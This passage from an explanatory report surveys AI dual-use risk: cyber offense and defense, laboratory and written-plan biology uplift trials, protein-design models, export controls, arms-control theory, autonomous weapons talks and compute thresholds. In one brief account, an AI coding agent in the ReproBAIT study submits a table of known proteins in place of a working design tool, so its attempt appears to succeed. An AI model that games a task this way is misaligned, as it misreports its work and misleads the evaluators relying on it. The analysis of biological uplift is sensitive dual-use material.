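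The case for a pause is that a stolen method could help an attacker years before the world has changed its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI argue for continuing because early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also calls it unwise to tell the laboratories to stop.

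Soghoian is also uneasy about the NSA's role. The agency both protects government systems and breaks other people's codes, so it could use early knowledge of a weakness for either purpose. He asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants independent cryptographers briefed and free to speak, because frightened organisations may rush their upgrades and bring down important systems. Naming the affected methods would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look.

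### The balance in the long run

People who expect attackers to gain point to speed and cost. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from the British think tank BISI, argues that finding and exploiting flaws is becoming cheaper, faster and less dependent on scarce experts. R&D World quotes Elia Zaitsev, the technology chief of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has shrunk from months to minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection and is a Glasswing partner, so it has an interest in making the threat sound urgent. The small share of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard is more persuasive, because Anthropic had no reason to understate it.

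Anthropic thinks defenders will eventually win, after a dangerous period. Its main argument is that developers will use the same models to catch flaws before releasing a program. A patch also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim's system. Mozilla's 271 repairs show how many flaws a well-staffed developer can fix. Palo Alto Networks, another partner, included over five times as many patches as usual in a recent release.

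Neither side's evidence measures how many attacks succeed, which matters most. Break-ins can increase even as defenders repair more flaws. Suppose an attacker knows ten flaws, picked at random from all those in a program, and needs only one of them to work. If defenders have repaired 90% of the program's flaws, the attacker still has a 65% chance that at least one of the ten remains. If they have repaired 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. Defenders may therefore see little benefit until they have repaired nearly all the flaws, when the benefit becomes large.

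How close they get will vary by program. New code brings new flaws, so a developer has to find them faster than its programmers add them. A browser company with paid staff and automatic updates can plausibly do this. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may not manage it even with a free copy of the best model. The owner of an old device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates will have no patch to install.

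## How much does biological risk depend on who uses the model?

Unlike breaking into a computer, starting an outbreak requires physical work with living material. AI can explain that work and help plan it, but a person or a robot still has to carry it out. How much a model adds to the danger therefore depends heavily on what its user can already do in a laboratory.

The risk also depends on the kind of model. General-purpose chat models answer questions, explain techniques and suggest why an experiment failed, so the usual worry is that they help beginners. Biological design models are specialised programs for tasks such as predicting how a protein folds or proposing new proteins with a chosen property. Their output is of little use to someone who can't make and test the protein, so they mainly extend what trained scientists can do. The generator that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was a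 similar program for chemistry.

### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 gave beginners AI models of roughly the same generation and got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on problems they could solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. In both trials, the comparison group could search the internet but not use AI.

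| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 beginners, 47 of them with a science or engineering background | 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology questions and computing problems | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Main result | AI users were 4.2 times as accurate | 5.2% of AI users finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the others |
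| 95% interval | 2.6 to 6.9 times as accurate | 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely to finish |

Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts working without AI on four of the eight question sets. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of those four, though they had ample time and the experts had at most half an hour for each question. The AI models often scored higher on their own than the beginners did using them, which suggests that the beginners didn't know how to make full use of them.

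A research group called Active Site ran the laboratory trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 people in that group finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

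AI did help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. AI users had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data would also fit a slight hindrance or more than a doubling of the chance of success.

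So few people finished the core tasks that the trial was a weak test. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates the team saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't greatly improve beginners' chances, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

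Almost nobody expected success rates this low. In a companion survey, biologists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), made the same comparison with OpenAI's o1 model and participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

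### Written plans

Most other trials have asked people to write a plan, which experts then grade. Writing a plan tests more than a quiz does, because the parts have to fit together, but it still involves no laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials that found no clear benefit from AI. OpenAI gave 100 people either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone, and found at most a mild gain in accuracy that was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and those written without one.

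Newer models have produced larger effects in some trials and not in others. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials, including Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which the model's users scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group. Its own trial is by far the largest, with 527 teams of non-experts in three groups, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sixty-seven specialists took part, and those who graded the work didn't know which group it came from. They judged the uplift to be below the level of concern overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons, and they were least concerned about biology. That judgment depends on the threshold the researchers chose as well as on how the teams performed.

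The measured risk also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked 20 beginners to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used its new model, Beam. The comparison group of ten used Kimi K3, a model that was already available, rather than the internet alone. This is a sensible way to estimate what one more release would add. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one, small increases in risk can accumulate without anyone objecting to the total. Ten releases that each multiplied a beginner's chance of success by 1.1 would together multiply it by about 2.6.

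### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Biologists call skill that comes only from practice "tacit knowledge". A beginner with perfect instructions can still contaminate a dish of cells because they lack it. On this view, the result of the laboratory trial is unsurprising, since a chatbot can't do the physical work.

Some of the trial's details support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

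In November 2026, however, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risk, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looks at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials before doing any laboratory work. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 56 seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed for lack of manual skill.

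According to the notebooks, many participants requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. So 27 of the 44 failures began with a wrong choice, the kind a good adviser could have corrected at the computer. Among the 29, the success rate was 41%. The others might have succeeded less often even with the right materials and method, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful in the practical work.

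Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The older models also did much worse on badly worded questions, which are the kind beginners ask. If this is right, part of the barrier the trial measured is already gone. Finding out how much would take another laboratory trial, and Reflection is in the early stages of running some.

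Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that an attacker's inexperience is poor protection. Active Site's results give them some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be hard without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, even though Active Site provided the building, equipment and supplies, and set the tasks separately so that nobody had to combine them into one project. A real attacker would lack those advantages but wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

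### What trained scientists gain

A trained biologist is less likely to be misled by a wrong answer and knows which question to ask next. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from AI, because they already have the basic skills. For scientists from neighbouring fields, AI may instead fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who already works carefully in a laboratory, for example, may need to learn only the biology.

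There is less evidence on experts than on beginners, and all of it comes from written work. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, half of the participants were experts with doctorates and half were students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The effect was clearer by 2026. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

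No published trial seems to measure how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. This gap matters because trials often report uplift as a ratio, and the same ratio adds far more risk when the user starts with a better chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious beginner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and a malicious expert has a 1 in 100 chance. If AI makes both 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it adds 4 in a million to the beginner's chance and 4 in a thousand to the expert's. Malicious beginners would have to outnumber malicious experts by a thousand to one to add as much risk in total.

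Beginners still matter because they far outnumber experts, but a developer can't conclude much about the total danger from a trial in which undergraduates failed. The trials focus on beginners partly because they are easier to recruit, and because many researchers and officials fear that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt a biological attack.

### Design models and the general models catching up with them

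Specialised tools have been most successful with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the scientists behind Rosetta, which helps design proteins, and AlphaFold2, which predicts their shapes. A researcher might use one program to propose a protein's shape, another to find a sequence of building blocks that folds into it and a third to discard the weak candidates. Until recently, a person had to know which programs to use and how to connect them.

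General models are now learning to do this work themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five chosen targets. The model did this by reasoning about their shapes and writing ordinary computer code. A laboratory tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target.

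*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), compares this with the 19% success rate that the developers of RFdiffusion, a leading specialised program, reported in their original paper. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the sequences for its shapes and choose which candidates to test. In a second experiment, which began with known antibodies and similar molecules, the redesigned versions still bound in about two-thirds of cases. On one computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

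General models can also build specialised tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio tested this in October 2026 (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, *ReproBAIT*, 2026). They gave four AI coding agents the training data behind three published tools, along with either the full paper on each tool or only its abstract. Each agent had 12 hours and one graphics processor to build a working copy.

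The best agent, Claude Opus 5, matched the original molecule-design tool and slightly beat a well-known protein tool on the one measure the researchers scored. An attempt at either tool cost less than $20 on average. Given only the abstract, the agent still did about as well as the original on the protein tool's measure, so withholding the details of a method may not protect much. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to, but the researchers found that it had submitted a table of known protein structures instead of a program that designs new ones. The agents may also have remembered some published code from their training, in which case a secret tool would be harder to copy than these were.

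AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that some developers release only part of a biological AI tool, either to protect their business or to keep the tool from people who might misuse it. Withholding the rest doesn't work well for either purpose if an agent can rebuild the tool from a public description. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at running protein-design projects and reproducing published biology tools.

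These results weaken but don't erase the division between chat models for beginners and design models for experts. Of the 322 proteins that OpenAI's partner tested, 287 showed no binding, and nobody could have identified the other 35 without a laboratory. A success rate of one in nine is good enough for a team that can test hundreds of candidates, but a beginner with the same list wouldn't know where to start. The first people to benefit from a general model's specialist abilities will therefore be scientists, including the few who mean harm.

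### Judging a few capabilities, or restricting the data

Nearly every biological model has some potential for misuse, so a rule that covered all "dual-use" models would cover most of the field. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes that developers and governments instead concentrate on the few capabilities that could lead to very large harm, above all outbreaks that could grow into pandemics, and test for them before a model's release. A model that helped someone make a disease spread more easily between people would get close attention, while one that designs enzymes for washing powder would not, even if someone could think of a way to misuse it.

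Testing models for a fixed list of dangerous abilities is similar to requiring that a technology show potential for large-scale harm before it counts as dual-use. It would spare most scientists any extra work, and it gives testers a definite question to answer. But the list has to be right, and general models keep gaining abilities that their developers didn't plan. A list from 2025 might not include the ability that matters in 2027. Testers also need to check for dangerous abilities without producing dangerous results, so many of them use harmless stand-ins.

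The test doesn't separate the capabilities on the list into good and bad ones either. Health officials want to predict which new variant of a virus will spread fastest so that they can prepare a vaccine for it, and an attacker could use the same model to make the same prediction. A short list helps a government choose which capabilities to examine, but the government still has to decide who may use them.

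Another proposal would intervene earlier, by restricting the data used to train models. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2026 that most biological data should stay open, but that only approved researchers should have access to a small part of it, chiefly data that links a dangerous pathogen's genes to how it spreads or causes disease. A model trained without this data should be worse at predicting these traits. Because the restricted part is small, most scientists would hardly notice, and a developer might be able to remove one harmful ability without affecting the model's other abilities.

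The *ReproBAIT* experiment gives this idea some indirect support. The agents didn't need most of the details of a tool's design, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave them the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a tool without it. Guarding data may therefore be more effective than guarding code. Much of the relevant data has been public for years, though, and a government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the proposal would work best for measurements that nobody has made yet. It would have less effect on chat models, which learn a good deal of biology from textbooks and papers, and it would slow down vaccine researchers waiting for approval.

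### AI as a defence against disease

The same skills help people trying to stop outbreaks. Diagnostic tests and antibody treatments both need a molecule that sticks to the pathogen and to little else. A model that can design such molecules could help produce a test for a new virus soon after scientists work out the shape of its proteins. If the virus mutated and an existing antibody stopped working, researchers could ask a model for altered versions of the antibody and test a few hundred of them. Vaccine designers face a related problem, since they need a protein that looks enough like part of the virus to train the immune system.

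OpenAI made this argument in May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which announced a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology. OpenAI wrote that advanced AI "should meaningfully advantage those defenders". It will take some years to see how far the programme achieves this aim.

Defenders start with an advantage because nearly all trained biologists are well-intentioned and have laboratories, colleagues and public money. If AI helps skilled people most, it therefore mainly helps defenders. Their large handicap is that a medicine must not only bind to its target but also be safe, stable and possible to manufacture in quantity. AI can shorten the design stage from months to days, but a vaccine still has to go through trials in people and then reach them, while an attacker doesn't need to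 run safety trials. Better detection may therefore be worth more than better design, since an outbreak that doctors notice two weeks earlier gives every later measure two more weeks to work.

### How large is the risk?

Experts who have read the same trials still disagree. Jia and colleagues think people rely too much on beginners' lack of skill, while MIT Technology Review Japan reported that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough. Experts disagree partly because a trial takes months to run and analyse, so its models are out of date by the time anyone reads the results. Someone who thinks the 2025 trial is still a good guide to the risk will worry less than someone who thinks better advice would have helped many of its participants succeed.

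They also disagree about how many people would try. According to MIT Technology Review Japan, Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens. Those users could be would-be attackers, but they could also be students, novelists or people testing the filter, and none of the uplift trials measures intent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is the most direct attempt to connect a trial with real danger. In it, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. They thought such a finding would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in outbreak risk makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles and beginners are only one of several sources of danger.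 Even so, a doubled chance of an outbreak would be serious, and at the upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate, the models of 2025 already made beginners 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Better evidence may have persuaded them, or they may simply have adjusted their estimates to match the group.

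## Why do export controls and arms treaties fit general capabilities poorly?

Governments have long used export controls and arms treaties to keep dangerous technology out of foreign hands. Export controls restrict what a government's own companies may send abroad, while arms treaties limit what each participating government may build or do. Both have worked tolerably well for nuclear technology and long-range rockets, which have civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why AI is hard to control.

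In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a better explanation, at least for treaties. They observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. They argue that a treaty's prospects depend partly on what governments must learn about each other to trust it, and on what they reveal about themselves in the process.

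### What inspectors need to see, and what else they might see

A government will seldom give up a weapon unless it can check that its rival has done the same. How much checking it needs depends on *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers build them differently and users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship's heavy guns and armour are visible, so a spy can count battleships from outside the shipyard, but when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, someone has to go inside to check.

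On-site inspections can reveal more than inspectors need to know. How much they reveal depends on *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and foreign inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it made none. They might also learn the weak points of other military drones, where the country would build more in wartime, and how a company makes its best power systems. By contrast, inspectors at an isolated nuclear plant would learn very little about the army.

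Low distinguishability makes inspection necessary, and high integration makes it dangerous. Where a technology has both, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which governments reject almost every possible agreement. The four combinations look like this:

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Long-range rockets after 1970: treaties with several kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
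| High integration | Warships: treaties that relied on spying instead of inspections | Space technology after 1970: repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons, but no treaty |

Negotiators can cope with a technology that has many uses, or with one whose civilian and military uses can't be separated, but a technology with both features is much harder for them to control. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and nobody can remove one ability and keep the other. Governments still accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because nuclear plants are few and stand apart from other military activity. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear secrets. Ships have a huge range of uses, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors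 because warships were easy to recognise.

### Rockets, satellites and germs

Rockets are an example of how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed.

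By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites, while the armed forces had moved their missiles into underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence could easily tell them apart. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first major limits on long-range missiles.

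Other scholars credit fear after the Cuban missile crisis, the rough equality of the two arsenals, or better spy satellites for the deal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these made a deal more attractive, but point out that the 1971 estimate focused on differences between the rockets. The explanations are hard to separate completely, because recognizing a silo by its distinctive features requires seeing it from above.

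Space technology, by contrast, became harder to control by treaty as it advanced. In the 1960s the US and the Soviet Union could easily identify each other's satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contained no provisions for verification. Then spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so during talks on anti-satellite weapons the Soviets repeatedly asked for limits on the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and they also concluded that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would expose too much about their own forces. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

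This is better evidence for the theory than the rocket case alone, because the same two governments signed a missile agreement in 1979 and agreed to detailed missile inspections in 1987. Bad relations can't easily explain why they succeeded with missiles and failed with satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe's full data cover 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. They code 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. This result is impressive, though they both defined the categories and assigned the cases to them. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, which they count as strong support although their table records no attempt to negotiate a treaty on them.

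Biotechnology since 1953 is the exception in the dead zone because a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans germ weapons. But the convention has no system of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it for years with a large secret programme. An article in War on the Rocks explains that verification is difficult because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. It adds that ordinary politics also helped sink the verification talks. Vaynman and Volpe treat the convention as partial support for their theory. If it is, the theory allows for treaties in the dead zone but suggests that nobody will be able to enforce them.

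### Does the theory apply to AI?

Vaynman and Volpe end their article by predicting that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any clue to its purpose found only in the code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings. Governments would refuse, because the same algorithms could reveal how other weapons and commercial products work.

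The reasoning is plausible, and general models make the difficulty worse. Converting a civilian model to military use may take only new instructions. An inspector with full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also copy the whole model, which isn't possible when inspecting a missile. A technique for checking a narrow claim about a model without revealing its weights would weaken this argument considerably.

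But the prediction goes beyond the data, because Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out technologies that can't be weapons or weapon platforms on their own. These include components (such as microprocessors), technologies that improve other weapons (such as electricity), and manufacturing methods. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their criterion would have excluded most of it. They explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it deserved, because governments never had much to gain from limiting electricity.

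Governments may have much to gain from agreements on AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step requires inspecting a model. Both resemble the rules Vaynman and Volpe recommend for the dead zone, which cover what states do instead of what they possess. The drawback, they say, is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

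### How export control works

A government can impose export controls without foreign signatures or inspectors abroad, so they avoid some of these problems. They rely mainly on a list of dual-use items that need a licence, each described by technical parameters. Rules on end use and end users extend the controls to unlisted products, for which a company may need a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the product in a weapons programme, or if the government has named the buyer as a risk.

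Machine tools suit this system well. Many countries control milling machines that can move along five axes at once and return to the same position within about a thousandth of a millimetre, with looser limits for larger machines. These limits are a good guide to danger because some weapon parts need that precision and most furniture doesn't. A machine's precision also stays much the same after it is sold. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union advanced machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers, after telling officials they were a simpler model. The fraud succeeded, but an official could have checked the description by looking at the machine.

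No comparable number exists for a general model. The amount of computation used in training roughly indicates how capable a model is overall, but not whether it is good at finding software flaws or troubleshooting virus experiments in a lab. A score on a dangerous task would come closer, but it can rise after export, when the buyer trains the model further or connects it to other software. A control-list entry broad enough to allow for this would also cover the models that most customers want for translation and bookkeeping.

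Model weights are also harder to stop at a border than heavy equipment, because someone can send them over the internet and the recipient can make as many copies as they like. End-use rules don't require a precise description of the model, but they work best when a seller has a few large customers and can question each of them. They fit poorly when a company puts a model online for anyone to download, because the company has no buyers to question.

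### American controls on chips and weights

The United States began by controlling exports of hardware, with a rule on advanced chips for China that took effect on 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) recounts. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The chipmaker Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its leading chip that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, which put it outside the rule. A year later, the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and rewrote the test around processing power.

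The episode shows the strengths and weaknesses of a control list. Nvidia knew exactly what it could sell and designed a product to fit the limits. The government could close the gap by changing a few numbers, but it took a year to do so, and Chinese companies could legally stock up in the meantime.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to extend export controls to AI models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Some domestic laws also use compute thresholds of this kind. The framework exempted models with published weights. This exemption was hard to avoid, since files can't be recalled from the public internet, but it limited the control to weights that companies were already keeping private. The control's practical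 value would have been in preventing transfers of those weights to insecure data centres abroad.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the main requirements, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. The department objected that the framework burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

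The older chip controls on China remained in place, but in January 2026 the department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, one of its more powerful chips, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. AsiaOne reported in October that the controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese rivals were finding workarounds.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Token Runner counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day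 of the announcement, while public consultation ran until 15 November.

Some entries are narrow enough to list because they depend on a model's training data or customers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. An official can establish what data a developer used or which ministry an agent works for, so the list doesn't have to specify what the model can do.

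The entries on computer security are more difficult. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code but only restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. This distinction is sensible because defenders need to find flaws, and it works for a program built to do one job. But a general model that writes good code may do both, and officials would have to decide whether it counts as banned technology, restricted technology or neither.

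China's draft also has broad exemptions. AsiaOne reports that it excludes access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, along with technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that online access stays exempt even when the service runs on a controlled model. On 22 October, the same account said that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

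These exemptions make sense if the aim is to keep China's most valuable know-how at home without losing foreign customers. They serve the ministry's other stated aim, preventing misuse, less well, because a foreign criminal doesn't need a model's weights to use it over the internet. The best argument for exempting online access is that the provider can still refuse requests and close accounts, but then the protection comes from the provider, not the export list. Developers of open-source models can't do either once people run the models on their own computers.

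### The autonomous weapons talks

Negotiators at the United Nations in Geneva have instead started from what a weapon does on the battlefield, rather than from the AI inside it. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, paraphrased here as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and lethally attack a target without intervention by a human operator. A spreadsheet assistant and a medical chatbot fall outside this description, however capable they are. ThePrint reported that the main duty under discussion was "context appropriate human judgment and control".

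A rule of this kind largely avoids the problem of breadth because it concerns one thing a commander might do with a model, so it doesn't need to list everything the model might do. But deciding what counts as part of the weapon is harder than it looks. A December 2025 draft by the expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The September text covers those "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks the change could matter because modern forces link sensors, analysis software and launchers in shifting networks. He warns that something might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed information into an attack. On that reading, a general platform such as the Pentagon's Maven, which handles both logistics and targeting, could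 fall partly inside the definition.

On 21 November the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend the next two years drawing up an international instrument on "killer robots". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some governments objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). Because the convention works by consensus, the agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

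Politics explains much of that outcome, but checking compliance would be hard even among willing governments. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. Investigators might find evidence in the records of a particular attack, if the attacking army kept them and handed them over. Vaynman and Volpe already place drones from 2006 onward in the dead zone. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore end up like the ban on germ weapons, which has a clear rule but no means of verifying compliance. Such a rule can still be useful because it gives officers a reason to refuse an order and other governments a reason to protest.

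### Counting chips instead of judging models

Computing hardware looks like a more promising point of control because it is physical. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, each chip has measurable specifications, and training a leading model takes many of them. For example, if a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling, which is difficult to hide from satellites or an electricity company.

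An inspector could count those chips without reading any code. Counting would reduce the harm from disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe, but a visit to a data centre might still reveal something about its customers or defences.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A building full of them looks the same whether they are training a translation system or a system for choosing bombing targets. Chips are easy to tell apart from other goods, but their military and civilian uses are no easier to tell apart than a model's. Chip controls therefore limit everything the buyer can do with computing power, so a country cut off from the best chips has less of it for medical research as well as for weapons. That may be acceptable when the concern is a rival government's overall strength, but it is a crude way to deal with one dangerous capability.

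There are also ways around the control. Smugglers can move chips across borders, and a company can rent computing power in a country where the chips are legal. Restrictions give a government a strong reason to build its own industry, and China's draft list already includes the design of advanced AI chips. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, they will need only 2,900 chips instead of 29,000. Running a copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it.

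Limits on large computing clusters have almost no effect on small specialised models. They would not have affected the generator that proposed toxic molecules, which ran on a drug company's own server, or the coding agents that rebuilt published biology tools, which had one graphics processor each.

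## Should laws regulate the use, the model or the capability?

Governments have much more power over AI companies at home than export lists and treaties give them over rivals abroad. A legislature can make a company test a model, report accidents or withdraw a product, and fine it for refusing. But the legislature must first decide what triggers these duties. A law can apply to what someone does with AI, to a class of models, or to a dangerous ability wherever it appears. The European Union has rules on uses and on models, and the United States briefly had a rule that named dangerous abilities.

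### Rules on uses

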